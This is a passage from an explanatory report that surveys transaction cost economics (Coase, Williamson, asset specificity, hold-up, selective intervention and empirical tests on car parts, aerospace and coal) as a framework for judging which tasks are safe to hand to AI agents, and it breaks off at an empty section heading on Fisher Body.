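# Transaction cost economics and which tasks are safe to hand to AI agents

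## Why does a firm do some work itself and buy the rest?

Transaction cost economics studies what it costs people to arrange work between them, as distinct from what it costs to do the work. Its central case is the make-or-buy decision, the choice between doing an activity inside an organisation and paying an outsider to do it. The British economist Ronald Coase raised the problem in 1937, and from 1971 the American economist Oliver Williamson built it into a theory with testable predictions. Coase won the Nobel prize in economics in 1991 and Williamson in 2009.

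A factory with two hundred employees has to work out their wages every month, deduct the tax, send the money and deal with complaints. It can employ a clerk to do this or hire a payroll company, which can probably do it more cheaply because it spreads the cost of its software and tax experts over hundreds of employers. The same reasoning favours buying cleaning, machine repairs and bookkeeping. It isn't obvious where that reasoning stops, yet factories still do a great deal of work themselves.

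### Coase's question

In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase noticed that economists had two unconnected accounts of how production is organised. In one, prices organise it. When a kind of labour earns more in one trade than in another, workers move until the difference disappears. In the other, an employer decides who does what, and a workman changes departments because his boss orders him to, regardless of relative wages. Coase asked why firms exist at all if prices can coordinate production with nobody in charge.

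Coase argued that firms do some work themselves because using the market has costs. A buyer has to find out the going prices and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. Employment replaces that series of contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow the employer's directions, within limits, for a wage. When a factory with its own payroll clerk adds a night shift, it can tell the clerk to include the new workers without negotiating another contract.

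Coase also argued that the further ahead a contract reaches, the less a buyer can sensibly specify, because the buyer doesn't yet know which of several things it will want. So the buyer agrees to a service in general terms and settles the details later. Coase thought that once the buyer directs the work in this way, the relationship may already amount to a firm, and he conceded that nobody can draw a hard line between a firm and a long contract.

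If organising work inside a firm saves money, why doesn't one enormous firm produce everything? Coase offered several reasons, chiefly that management gets worse with size. Each extra activity costs more to organise than the last, and the person in charge makes more mistakes about where to put people and equipment. A firm therefore grows until organising one more transaction inside costs as much as carrying it out on the market, or as much as another firm would spend to organise it. New technology moves that point, but the direction is hard to predict. The telephone made it cheaper to run a firm spread over many places, which favours larger firms, but it also made it cheaper to deal with outsiders. Coase noted that firms shrink if the second saving is bigger.

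### Production cost and transaction cost

The clerk's hours and the software licence are production costs. Transaction costs are the costs of arranging, adapting, checking and enforcing an exchange. In *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, Williamson (1985) compared them to friction in a machine, and complained that economists, unlike physicists, habitually assumed friction away and then forgot they had done so.

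Some of these costs arise before the contract is signed. The factory has to choose a payroll company, then draft and negotiate an agreement with some protection built in. Others arise afterwards, and Williamson thought economists had neglected these. Suppose the contract specifies one procedure, and both sides later realise that another would have been better. They have to bargain over who benefits from the change, and they may settle on a compromise that is worse than the procedure they both had in mind. The costs he counts after signing are those of a poor fit between the contract and what the two sides need, haggling, running whatever body settles disputes, and making promises secure.

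An organisation tries to keep down the total of what the work itself costs and what it costs to manage. In an invented example, a payroll company charges a factory £30,000 a year, and the factory spends another £10,000 dealing with it. Doing payroll in-house would cost £45,000 plus £4,000 for supervision, so buying is cheaper, at £40,000 against £49,000. The factory then adopts an unusual bonus scheme that changes every few weeks. Each change has to be negotiated with the payroll company, which raises the cost of dealing with it to £25,000, while the cost of supervising an in-house clerk rises only to £6,000. Doing payroll in-house is now cheaper, at £51,000 against £55,000, although the price of the work itself hasn't changed.

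Explaining a firm's choice doesn't require exact transaction costs, because only the difference between the alternatives matters. But if economists can assume a hidden transaction cost wherever one is convenient, they can explain every arrangement after the fact and predict none. Williamson responded by naming in advance the features of a transaction that should influence the choice most, mainly how specialised the work is to one relationship, how much is uncertain and how often the work recurs.

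### Two assumptions about people

Why should a contract need so much attention after the parties have signed it? Williamson's explanation rests on two assumptions about human beings.

One is bounded rationality, which he took from the economist and organisation theorist Herbert Simon. People try to choose sensibly, but they can't foresee everything or work out every consequence of what they do foresee. Williamson (2002) therefore argues in *The Theory of the Firm as Governance Structure* that all complex contracts are unavoidably incomplete, meaning that situations will arise that the agreement doesn't cover. The factory's payroll contract may cover overtime, sick pay and late filing, but not a temporary wage subsidy that the government later announces with its own forms and deadlines.

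A gap of this kind would do little harm if both sides could count on each other to fill it fairly. Williamson's other assumption is that they can't always. He called this problem opportunism and defined it as "self-interest seeking with guile", a definition he acknowledged in *Opportunism and its Critics* (Williamson, 1993) had proved controversial. Opportunism covers deceit, and also breaking the spirit of an agreement while keeping to its letter. *Does Transaction Cost Economics Need Opportunism?* (Klein, 2006) responds to a commentator's question about why economists need the term when they already assume that people pursue their own interests. A self-interested person can drive a hard bargain and then honour it. Where opportunism is possible, Klein explains, nobody can take for granted that a partner will keep promises unless some safeguard is in place. In the payroll case, the company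 might demand a steep fee for the subsidy forms because it knows that the factory can't change provider before Friday.

In his Nobel lecture, *Transaction Cost Economics* (2009), Williamson granted that most people do what they say most of the time, and that some do more than they promised. He was interested in the exceptions, when something unforeseen happens and a lot of money depends on who gives way.

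The argument needs both assumptions. If people could foresee everything, they would write a contract for every eventuality, leaving no gaps to exploit. If people were never opportunistic, a general promise to behave reasonably would cover anything the contract missed. Together, the two assumptions make the choice of arrangement matter, at least where neither side can easily take its business elsewhere.

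Critics have accepted much of this but doubt that opportunism matters so much. The essay *Opportunism is not the only reason why firms exist* accepts that opportunism is real and does not reject the theory, but argues that contracts also fail for several other likely reasons, so Williamson's emphasis misidentifies why firms organise as they do. This seems right, although the remedy still depends on why the contract failed. A payroll company that honestly misreads a tax rule produces the same wrong payslips as one that cuts corners on purpose, and the factory needs someone to check the payslips in either case. But a penalty clause may deter a cheat and do very little about a misunderstanding.

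### Market, hierarchy and hybrid

Williamson called the arrangement under which work is done its governance mode. *The Economics of Governance* lists the main modes as spot markets, hierarchies and hybrids, his term for the various long-term contracts that fall between the two.

Under the market mode, the factory pays the payroll company a fixed price. The company keeps whatever it saves, so it has a strong reason to work efficiently. But the factory can't give it orders, so changes require renegotiation, and disputes can end up in court. Under hierarchy, the factory employs a clerk and has authority over the work. The clerk gains little from cutting the cost of payroll and so has less reason to try, but a manager can change the clerk's work the same day. Courts generally refuse to hear disputes between departments of the same firm unless someone shows fraud, illegality or a conflict of interest,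 so the firm, in Williamson's account, is its own court of last resort.

Tadelis and Williamson (2012) argue in their handbook chapter *Transaction Cost Economics* that the weaker incentives inside firms serve a purpose. A department that doesn't depend on its own profits has less to lose when a manager asks it to change course for the good of the firm. Combining strong incentives with strong central control would be, in their words, a "recipe for conflict", because each unit would fight any instruction that cut into its earnings.

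Hybrids fall between doing the work in-house and buying it on the market. The parties stay independent but sign a long contract with some safeguards. Tadelis and Williamson's example is a thirty-two-year coal supply agreement between the Nevada Power Company and the Northwest Trading Company. Such contracts may provide for formal audits, disclosure of information, or a way to settle disputes out of court. A factory could have a similar arrangement with its payroll company, with a five-year contract, a right to inspect the records and an arbitrator agreed on in advance.

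Williamson argued that a firm can't buy a supplier and keep all the benefits of its independence, because that would depend on promises nobody can enforce. Suppose the factory buys the payroll company, lets it run as before, and steps in only when that brings a net gain. If this policy, which Williamson called selective intervention, worked, the merged firm would never do worse than the two separate ones, and by repeating it the firm could absorb the whole economy. But the factory now controls the accounts and can shift profits away from the payroll unit, so the unit's managers have less reason to work as hard as they used to. They also have less reason to look after equipment that now belongs to the factory. And the factory may interfere for its own benefit, then claim that doing so brought a net gain. Tadelis and Williamson conclude that bringing work in-house changes how people do it,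 for better and for worse, which gives firms a reason to leave some work outside.

### Adapting to what nobody foresaw

If contracts always have gaps, much depends on how well each arrangement handles events that the agreement didn't foresee. Transaction cost economists call changing the work in response to such events "adaptation", and Tadelis and Williamson treat it as the central problem of economic organisation. They credit the insight to two writers who had quite different things in mind.

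The economist Friedrich Hayek, writing in 1945, was concerned with how markets adapt through prices. In Tadelis and Williamson's example, when petrol prices rose sharply in 2008, car makers began to invest in vehicles that ran on other forms of energy. They didn't need instructions or an explanation of why oil had become scarce, because the higher price was enough to act on. The organisation theorist Chester Barnard, writing in 1938, was concerned with administration, where people adapt together because someone deliberately coordinates them. Payroll needs both kinds of adaptation. When the tax rate changes, every payroll company updates its software to keep its customers. When a factory moves to a four-day week, production planning, personnel and payroll all have to switch on the same Monday, and a price signal won't coordinate them.

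Tadelis and Williamson use Boeing as an example of a firm that relied too heavily on the market. They say it outsourced work on the 787 Dreamliner on a scale it had never attempted before. In the last quarter of 2007, the suppliers were so occupied, and sometimes overwhelmed, by their own problems that they neglected the needs of the aircraft as a whole, and serious delays followed. They report that the trouble eased when Boeing bought the fuselage supplier in the summer of 2009. The example illustrates the mechanism, but it is a single case reported by two proponents of the theory, and they don't estimate what the aircraft would have cost if Boeing had built more of it from the start.

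### AI agents, and what "safe" means

An AI agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools to reach a goal someone has set. In late 2026 the typical agent is built around a large language model, a program trained on enormous quantities of text that can produce prose, computer code and commands. Software connects the model to tools such as a web browser, a file store or a company's accounting system. The model picks an action, the software carries it out and returns the result, and this repeats until the model finishes or someone stops it. To delegate payroll to an agent, a firm would write the agent's instructions, give it access to wage records and perhaps to a bank account, decide which steps need a person's approval, and check the output. The verification cost is what it takes to check one piece of delegated work well enough to rely on it. Under direct human control, a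 person does the task or decides each consequential step.

In this report, a task is safe to hand over if the expected harm from failures that the available checks miss is no greater than it would be if a person did the task, since payroll clerks make mistakes too. This includes harm to people who never agreed to the arrangement. If an agent underpays forty workers and nobody notices for two months, some of them may miss their rent, while the factory might only have to apologize and give them some back pay.

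Coase and Williamson wanted to explain which arrangement is cheaper for the parties that choose it, not which is safe, and a cheap arrangement can be dangerous to everyone else. Williamson also cautioned in 1985 that he was assuming hard-headed parties who understand, at least intuitively, what their contracts will lead to. He thought this assumption distorts less when firms deal with one another than when workers take jobs, because workers and their families tend to be too optimistic about vague assurances. A manager who is too optimistic about a new AI agent would fit the assumption poorly for the same reason.

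Tasks that are expensive to delegate may also be less safe to delegate. Unforeseen situations and work that is hard to check raise the cost of delegation, and they probably also make it easier for harmful errors to slip through. But this is an inference from a theory about cost, and until someone shows that it holds, a prediction that firms will hand a task to an agent is not evidence that the task is safe to hand over.

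## Which features of a task does the theory say decide the matter?

Williamson's three main predictors of whether a firm will do work itself or buy it are asset specificity, uncertainty and frequency. A manager can assess all three before giving the work to a payroll company, a clerk or an AI agent, although the results may differ for each. Asset specificity matters most, but it has less effect on its own than one might expect.

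### Asset specificity

Asset specificity is how much value an investment, a skill or a piece of knowledge loses when someone moves it to another use or another partner. Tadelis and Williamson use standard screws as an example of a product with none. Plenty of firms make them, plenty of firms buy them, and neither side needs to care who the other is. That changes once an investment suits one particular partner. Specificity comes in several kinds, and Klein, Crawford and Alchian (1978), in *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process*, supply examples of most of them:

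- Site specificity comes from location. Suppose several oil wells stand along one pipeline that leads to a cluster of refineries. Once everything is in place, the wells and the refineries are worth much less without that pipeline, and nobody can move them to another one.
- Physical specificity comes from the design of a thing. The dies that stamp the body panels of a Ford Mustang are nearly useless to any other car maker.
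- Human specificity comes from what people learn. A clerk who has spent two years mastering one factory's odd bonus scheme can't use that knowledge anywhere else.
- Dedicated assets are ordinary equipment that a supplier buys only because of one large customer. A bakery that adds a production line for a supermarket chain could sell the same bread to others, but it probably couldn't find enough buyers if the chain left.
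- Brand specificity comes from money sunk into a name. The sign above a franchised ice cream shop has little value to an owner who loses the franchise.
- Temporal specificity comes from timing. A newspaper needs its pages printed tonight, so a press in another city that is free on Thursday is no substitute.

Tadelis and Williamson point out that specificity can build up by accident, as people who work together pick up knowledge that is useful only to each other. A firm can also choose to reduce it. The factory could replace its bonus scheme with a standard one that any payroll company's software can handle, though the new scheme would suit it less well.

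Ownership deals with some of these kinds better than others. Ford can own its dies but not a mechanic's knowledge. Benjamin Klein and colleagues consider a machine that only one employee knows how to maintain. Buying the machine does not protect the firm from that employee, who can neglect it or demand more money almost as freely as an outside contractor could.

### From many suppliers to one

Suppose the factory invites bids to run its payroll and ten companies reply. They compete on roughly equal terms, so the factory gets a reasonable price. The winner then spends three months learning the bonus scheme and connecting its software to the factory's time clocks. If the factory wants to leave a year later, it will have to pay a rival to repeat that work, and some payslips will probably be wrong during the change. The payroll company would lose too, because its other customers have no use for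 what it learned.

Williamson called this the fundamental transformation, the change from many possible suppliers before a contract to dependence on one after it. It can happen without anyone cheating or shutting out competitors. He also notes in his Nobel lecture that the same few realistic partners remain when the contract comes up for renewal. The nine losing companies can bid again, but the winner only has to stay below their prices plus the cost of switching.

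Dependence allows hold-up, which means using a partner's dependence to extract better terms after the partner has committed. Klein and colleagues give the example of an owner who installs a printing press for a publisher at an agreed rent of $5,500 a day. Running the press costs the owner $1,500 a day and paying it off costs another $4,000, so the owner just breaks even. One other publisher could use the press where it stands but would pay at most $3,500 a day. If the owner moved it elsewhere, it would be worth the equivalent of $1,000 a day.

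Suppose the first publisher claims that business is bad and offers $3,600. The owner would never have bought a press for that rent, but the money is already spent and the other publisher would pay only $3,500, so the owner does best to accept and lose $1,900 a day. Without the other publisher, the offer could fall to just over $2,500 before the owner would do better to take the press out. Economists call the exposed amount, $2,000 a day with the other publisher and $3,000 without, an appropriable quasi-rent. It differs from a monopoly profit because the owner is stuck with this publisher even if the country has hundreds of presses and hundreds of publishers.

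The press owner can also exploit the publisher. A newspaper publisher with no other press available tonight will pay a lot to get the paper out, so the owner can invent a breakdown or unusually expensive maintenance to charge more. Klein and colleagues note that such deception is hard to prove in court. Even when the contract is clear, a threat to pull out the press can work because the publisher would lose so much while waiting for a ruling.

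Klein and colleagues argue that hold-up wastes resources as well as moving money from one party to the other, because people see it coming and protect themselves. The publisher may keep a spare press that isn't otherwise worth having, and the press's owner may install a less suitable one that would be easier to rent to someone else. In their example of car-body dies, they expect that neither side would invest if the dies belonged to a separate company. Putting the press and the newspaper under one owner removes the reason for these precautions, although that owner then has the cost of managing both.

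### Why uncertainty matters only together with specificity

Dependence would do little harm if the contract covered everything, even to a press owner with only one realistic customer. According to Tadelis and Williamson, trouble arises only when something happens that the contract doesn't cover, enough money is at stake for one side to abandon the spirit of the deal, and courts can't fill the gap quickly and competently.

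Courts are often slow to resolve contract disputes. Klein and colleagues describe how Westinghouse, the American engineering company, cancelled its contracts to supply uranium. Nearly three years later the courts still hadn't decided the lawsuits, and the customers that settled had accepted much less than their contracts promised. The case isn't clear evidence of opportunism, since Klein and colleagues acknowledge another economist's view that the parties had expected to share this kind of risk. But it shows that a written contract may offer little protection while a lawsuit is unresolved.

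Uncertainty without specificity is also fairly harmless. If the government changes the tax rules and a payroll company demands an excessive fee to update its software, a factory with an ordinary wage system can switch to a cheaper competitor, so it doesn't need a contract that anticipated the change.

Williamson separates the small surprises that partners handle easily from the rare large ones. For small surprises he borrows an idea from the American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn, who saw a business contract as a rough framework that the parties consult when in doubt and invoke in court only as a last resort. Williamson expects that framework to work less well when a large surprise comes. He also expects the gaps in a contract to become more serious as more features of the work have to fit together, as more things can disturb those features, and as the contract gets longer.

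The best-known illustration is Klein and colleagues' account of General Motors and Fisher Body. Around 1919, car makers were moving from open wooden bodies to closed metal ones, which required expensive stamping machines. If Fisher bought machines for General Motors' cars, General Motors could then demand a lower price. So in 1919 the companies signed a ten-year contract in which General Motors agreed to buy substantially all its closed bodies from Fisher. That protected Fisher, but it meant General Motors couldn't readily buy elsewhere if Fisher raised its price. The contract therefore also set the price at cost plus 17.6 per cent, barred Fisher from charging General Motors more than it charged others for similar bodies, and required arbitration of price disputes.

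Then car sales rose steeply and buyers switched to closed bodies, which made up more than 65 per cent of General Motors' output by 1924. Fisher was now making far more bodies per dollar of equipment, but the agreed price formula didn't pass that saving on, because it didn't count interest on capital as a cost and added a fixed percentage. General Motors thought the price was too high. It also wanted Fisher to build plants next to its own assembly plants. Fisher refused, which is understandable because such plants would have made it much more dependent on General Motors. General Motors completed a full merger in 1926.

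The parties foresaw the hold-up problem and wrote sensible clauses against it, but an unforeseen shift in demand turned those clauses into a source of conflict. It is less certain how far the story supports the theory. To show that General Motors was unhappy about the price, Klein and colleagues cite testimony that Alfred Sloan, who had run the company, gave in an antitrust case in 1952 and 1953, about 25 years after the merger. Sloan was recalling one side of a dispute, and he had reasons to present the merger as a practical necessity.

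### How often the work recurs

At first glance, frequent work should tend to move inside the firm. If the factory needs a payroll run every month, it can spread the cost of a payroll department over many runs, but nobody would create a department for a job that comes up once in ten years.

Tadelis and Williamson mention frequency, or how often a transaction recurs, only in a footnote because, they say, its implications are ambiguous. Repetition makes outside suppliers behave better, since a supplier that exploits a customer this year risks losing next year's contract, and its other customers may hear about it.

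Klein and colleagues explain how that restraint works. The buyer pays the supplier somewhat more than the work costs, and the supplier loses this premium for good if the buyer catches it cheating. The supplier does better by staying honest as long as the present value of the future premiums exceeds what it could gain at once by cheating. In an invented example, a payroll company could extract £20,000 by exploiting the factory at a bad moment, and the factory pays it a premium of £5,000 a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, a premium that continues indefinitely is worth £50,000 today, so the company does better by staying honest. If it expects only three more years of business, the premium is worth about £12,400, so it gains more by exploiting the factory.

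This restraint fails if both sides know which contract will be the last, because the supplier then has no future business to lose by cheating on it. The contract before it then offers no future reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier contract, so there is no basis for trust even at the start. Klein and colleagues suggest that a valuable brand name helps, because a company that can sell its reputation always has something to lose. So frequency can favour either doing the work in-house or buying it, depending on how large the one-off gain from cheating is compared with the value of future business.

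### Matching the work to the arrangement

Tadelis and Williamson combine these ideas in their discriminating alignment hypothesis. Transactions differ in their features, arrangements differ in how well they adapt to surprises, and people match the two to keep costs down. Work that needs no specific investment should go to the market. As specificity rises, the two sides have more need to adapt together, and the firm should do the work itself once the benefit of adapting together outweighs the weaker incentives and added bureaucracy of hierarchy. In between, the parties should choose a hybrid, which is a long contract with safeguards.

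Klein and colleagues observe that book publishers generally don't own presses, because a book can wait a few weeks and any press in the country will do. Newspaper publishers generally do own theirs, because a delay of a few hours can ruin the product and few presses are near enough. Magazines fall in between, and Klein and colleagues expect their publishers to use outside printers under long-term arrangements. The cost of losing a particular printer at a particular moment explains these differences better than printing technology does.

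Ménard (2004) quotes Williamson as saying in 1985 that he had once believed transactions in the middle range were hard to organise and therefore unstable, but had come to see them as much more common than he had thought.

One safeguard in this range is to create specificity on purpose. Klein and colleagues describe a case from an American antitrust file in which the ice cream chain Tastee-Freeze made its franchisees buy nearly all the equipment for making soft ice cream. The chain kept ownership of one patented part, the feeder, and rented it to them for a dollar a month. The rest of the equipment was worth much less without the feeder, so a franchisee who let quality slip and lost the franchise would also lose a good part of the investment. Klein and colleagues believe this was the purpose of the arrangement. They also warn that a dishonest chain could threaten to terminate an honest franchisee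 and make demands of its own.

Some economists doubt that high specificity always favors common ownership. *Asset Specificity and Vertical Integration* argues that it can sometimes lead firms to stay separate, if the parties make several kinds of investment at once and if what each could get by dealing with somebody else affects the bargain. This challenges the theory's logic, whether or not its predictions fit the evidence. Much of the standard argument assumes that more specificity simply means more exposure, which a common owner reduces. If ownership also changes which investments people choose to make, high specificity doesn't settle who should own what.

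### Two tasks in numbers

Tadelis and Williamson also turn the argument into a small mathematical model. A buyer wants something worth v. Its basic production cost is c, which the supplier can lower through effort. The model has two measures of difficulty, each between 0 and 1. Contractual incompleteness is the probability that something forces a change to the contract. Specificity is the probability that no competitor can step in to make that change. Costly adaptation happens only when a change is needed and no competitor can make it, so its probability is the product of the two measures, x.

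In the numerical example, market and hierarchy differ in two ways. First, an independent supplier's effort is twice as productive because the supplier controls its own methods. One unit of effort cuts production cost by 2 under market and by 1 under hierarchy, and an effort of e costs the supplier e²/2 in either case. Second, adaptation costs less under hierarchy. If the supplier bears a share s of its production costs, adaptation costs 2 + 4s under market and 1 + 4s under hierarchy. A larger share makes the supplier work harder, but also fight harder over any change.

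The supplier chooses the effort that pays best, which is 2s under market and s under hierarchy. The parties then choose the share that gives the largest total surplus, which is 1 − x under market. Under hierarchy it is 1 − 4x, and it falls to zero once x reaches 1/4, at which point the supplier simply gets its costs back. Putting these choices into the model gives

market surplus = v − c + 2 − 6x + 2x²

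hierarchy surplus = v − c − x, when x is at least 1/4.

(For smaller x, hierarchy surplus is v − c + 1/2 − 5x + 8x², which is below the market's.) The two surpluses are equal when 2 − 5x + 2x² = 0, and the only solution between 0 and 1 is x = 0.5. Below that the market gives the larger surplus, and above it hierarchy does.

Take two versions of the payroll job, both with a specificity of 0.9 because only the present provider understands the bonus scheme. In one factory the scheme rarely changes, and incompleteness is 0.3, so x is 0.27. In the other the managers revise it constantly, and incompleteness is 0.8, so x is 0.72. With v set at 20 and c at 10, the model gives these results:

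| Factory | Arrangement | Production cost | Cost of supplier's effort | Expected adaptation cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scheme rarely changes (x = 0.27) | Market | 7.1 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 10.5 |
| | Hierarchy | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 9.7 |
| Scheme often changes (x = 0.72) | Market | 8.9 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 8.7 |
| | Hierarchy | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 9.3 |

The factory with the stable scheme should buy its payroll and the other should run it in-house, although the provider is equally hard for both to replace, so specificity alone doesn't decide the matter. Uncertainty alone doesn't either, since in this example a job with a specificity of 0.4 should be bought even if the contract is certain to need changing.

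The supplier's share of its costs also falls. The payroll company bears 73 per cent in the stable factory but would bear only 28 per cent in the other factory, even if it remained independent. Tadelis and Williamson consider this the model's main addition to the verbal argument. Where costly adaptation is likely, strong incentives become a disadvantage, and weak incentives work better with central control than without it.

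The crossing point of 0.5 comes from the numbers they picked and isn't an estimate for real firms. Their more general result, that the relative advantage of hierarchy rises with specificity and with incompleteness, depends on assumptions they defend but don't prove, such as that adaptation costs less under hierarchy. The model can therefore show that the theory's claims are consistent with each other, and what follows if they're true, but not that they are true. They note that specificity and incompleteness might not reinforce each other under other formulas, but that the formulas they used are consistent with the results of a 1984 empirical study. The surplus also counts only the buyer and the supplier, so it leaves out harm to the workers unless that harm costs one of those two money.

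### Why not buy the supplier and leave it alone?

In the model, a firm must choose between the market, where production is cheap, and hierarchy, where adaptation is cheap. It would get both through selective intervention, which means buying a supplier and stepping in only when that brings a net gain. The economist Tracy Lewis argued in 1983 that a large established firm can always do at least as well as a small newcomer, because it can use any input just as the newcomer would and also gain by coordinating it with the rest of the business.

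In the numerical example, if a firm could combine the independent supplier's more productive effort with hierarchy's lower adaptation costs, the surplus would be v − c + 2 − 5x + 2x², which is higher than under either pure arrangement for every x between 0 and 1. The factory with the stable scheme would get 10.8 instead of 10.5, and the other factory would get 9.4 instead of 9.3.

Tadelis and Williamson answer that selective intervention depends on four promises, and that nobody can rely on any of them.

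The new owner promises to let the payroll unit keep its profits, but can reduce those profits to nothing by writing down the unit's equipment faster or paying less for payroll services. The unit's managers promise to take care of equipment they no longer own, but neglect takes a long time to show and is hard to prove. The owner also promises to give orders only when this produces a net gain for both combined, but it can misreport the circumstances that would justify an order.

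Finally, the owner promises to reveal the gains from its interventions and share them as agreed. This promise fails too, because the owner reports the gains and would have to pay out a share of them. Williamson adds that a larger firm has more office politics, so some interventions will happen because somebody wants more influence.

All four promises would hold if both sides and an arbitrator could see everything that happened, and if arbitration were free. Williamson's argument therefore depends on what people can observe and prove. Tadelis and Williamson rule out selective intervention in their model, which they acknowledge is an extreme position. A real contract can assign some decisions to one side and some to the other, and they claim only that it can't do so perfectly while contracts have gaps. Selective intervention may therefore work tolerably well in some cases. If a unit's profits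 are easy to calculate, its care of the equipment is easy to inspect, and the owner's interventions leave a record that an outsider could judge, the promises are easier to enforce, and a firm can get closer to combining market-like incentives with the owner's control.

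## Has the prediction held up for human work?

The theory predicts that firms will tend to keep work in-house when it is both specialised and hard to specify in advance. The ideal test would compare the cost of doing the same job in-house and contracting it out. Firms can't supply that comparison because they normally do a given job only one way, and their accounts don't list haggling as an expense. Most researchers therefore use an easier test. They rate many jobs by how specialised and uncertain they are, then check whether the ratings predict which jobs firms do themselves.

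Testing the prediction takes data on individual parts and contracts, since industry-wide figures would hide the differences that matter. In his Nobel lecture, Williamson quoted Herbert Simon's advice to follow the example of physicists. When measurement error is as large as the thing they want to measure, they look for a way to observe it at higher resolution instead of trying to extract more from the same data.

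### Car parts and aircraft parts

Monteverde and Teece (1982), in *Supplier Switching Costs and Vertical Integration in the Automobile Industry*, studied 133 components that General Motors and Ford used. They counted a component as made in-house if the company produced at least 80 per cent of what it needed.

Their main predictor was the engineering effort spent developing the component. Engineers who develop a new part learn things that never get into the drawings. If a supplier does the development, only the supplier has that knowledge when production starts, and the car maker would have to pay a rival supplier to acquire it. This is the fundamental transformation again, with know-how instead of machinery as the specific asset.

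Monteverde and Teece used a probit model, which converts a weighted sum of a component's features into the probability that it is made in-house. As they had predicted, components that took more engineering effort were more likely to be made in-house. They concluded that the two companies tend to design and make a component themselves when developing it would give a supplier a head start that the supplier could later exploit (reprinted in Acquisition Talk's *Vertical integration to prevent exploitation by suppliers*, 2022).

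The result fits the theory, but nobody observed a supplier exploiting a car maker. The study uses engineering effort as a proxy for the risk of hold-up, but a car maker may also keep the parts that need a lot of engineering because its engineers are good at them. General Motors also made more of its components than Ford did, even after the model controlled for the features of the parts, so something about the companies mattered too.

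Masten (1984), in *The Organization of Production*, applied the same approach to 1,887 components of a system that an aerospace contractor was building for the American government. The contractor's own staff provided the ratings. Masten treated a component as specialised if only this contractor could use it, and used its complexity as a measure of how hard it would be to write a complete contract. He estimated these probabilities that the contractor would make a component itself:

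| | Specialised design | Standard design |
|---|---|---|
| Complex | 92% | 2% |
| Not complex | 31% | under 1% |

A firm is almost certain to buy a complex part from an outside supplier if many other firms use the same part. If a part is specialised but simple, the chance that the firm makes it in-house is about a third. If it is both specialised and complex, the firm is nearly certain to make it in-house. This is roughly what the theory predicts.

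The table probably overstates how strongly the two features reinforce each other. On an S-shaped curve, the same increase in the score moves a probability much more near the middle than near zero. So a model of this kind will show complexity mattering much more for specialised parts even if complexity adds the same amount to every part's score. The ratings could also be biased, since staff who know that their firm makes a part may be more inclined to call it specialised.

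### Coal

The economist Paul Joskow avoided the problem of ratings by studying coal, where researchers can measure specificity using location and tonnage. His *Contract Duration and Relationship-Specific Investments* (1987) tests the theory's prediction about hybrids by examining the agreed length of nearly 300 contracts between coal suppliers and American electric utilities.

Joskow looked at three sources of dependence between power plants and coal mines. The first is location, since a plant at the mouth of a mine has no convenient alternative supplier and the mine has no convenient alternative buyer. The second is the region the coal comes from. Utilities in the eastern United States could choose among many mines and several ways to ship the coal, whereas western coal came from a few very large mines with limited transport. A boiler designed for one kind of coal also burns other kinds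 less well. The third is dedicated assets, the capacity a mine adds to serve one large customer, which Joskow measured by annual tonnage.

Joskow found that coal contracts for power plants at the mine mouth ran more than a decade longer than comparable ones. Western contracts were longer than eastern ones, and contracts with larger annual deliveries were also longer. In earlier work, he had found that utilities owned the mine mainly when the plant was at the mine mouth.

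Coal is probably the cleanest of the founding tests. Whether a power plant sits beside a mine is a physical fact, so this measure of specificity doesn't depend on a questionnaire, and coal is simple enough that a utility can judge it without rare skills. That simplicity also limits how far the result applies to work that is harder to check. Writing a contract that covers quantity, quality and price for many years is hard, but a utility can weigh and test each delivery.

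### What happens when researchers count all the tests

By the mid-1990s economists had applied the theory far beyond factories. In *Empirical Research in Transaction Cost Economics*, Shelanski and Klein (1995) covered franchising, corporate finance, multinational companies and company towns. They concluded that economists were increasingly accepting the theory's main predictions. This is Peter Klein, who also wrote about opportunism, not the Benjamin Klein of the Fisher Body study.

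David and Han (2004), in *A Systematic Assessment of the Empirical Support for Transaction Cost Economics*, reported less encouraging results. They chose 63 articles by fixed criteria and counted 308 statistical tests in them. About 47 per cent of the tests supported the theory, and most of the others found no reliable effect in either direction. Asset specificity had the most support, in about 60 per cent of its tests, while uncertainty had support in only about 24 per cent.

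If the theory were irrelevant, only about one test in forty would produce a statistically significant result in the predicted direction by luck, so both 47 per cent and 24 per cent are far above chance. But positive results are easier to publish, which inflates all these percentages by an unknown amount.

Counting significant results can also understate the evidence for a theory, because a small study can easily miss a real effect. Suppose twenty small studies each estimate an effect one standard error from zero, all in the same direction. None of the results is significant, so a count shows no support for the theory. But averaging the estimates shrinks the standard error by a factor of the square root of twenty, so the combined estimate is about 4.5 standard errors from zero, which is very strong evidence.

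In *Make, Buy, or Ally* (2006), Inge Geyskens, Jan-Benedict Steenkamp and Nirmalya Kumar combined results from about 200 studies. They found that the theory helps to explain the choice between making and buying, and between a simple purchase and a closer alliance. Asset specificity favoured hierarchy. The effect of uncertainty depended on its source. Unpredictable volumes and difficulty in judging a partner's conduct favoured hierarchy, while rapid technological change favoured the market.

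The finding about technology makes sense because a firm that owns an asset bears the loss when it becomes obsolete. A factory that writes its own payroll software has to replace it when better software appears, while one that rents its software can change provider. Uncertainty about whether an asset will become obsolete is therefore a reason not to own it, and Williamson gave this reason little weight in his statement of the theory.

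Uncertainty in general has done poorly in the tests, but defenders can fairly reply that the theory predicts an effect only when uncertainty is combined with specificity, so testing uncertainty alone doesn't test the theory's claim. This also means that many of the published tests provide little evidence for or against the theory. Researchers have hardly tested frequency, whose effect the theory leaves ambiguous.

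Macher and Richman (2008), in *An Assessment of Empirical Research in the Social Sciences*, reviewed research that applies the theory in law, political science, public policy, agriculture and health. They found considerable support for many of its central claims. They also noted that, with few exceptions, researchers outside business studies apply the theory piecemeal, for instance by borrowing one concept without the rest of the argument.

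Decades of data on human work support specificity as a predictor, but the evidence for the other predictors is patchy. A forecast about AI agents therefore has a much better-supported premise if it relies on specificity than if it relies on uncertainty alone.

### Did Fisher Body hold up General Motors?

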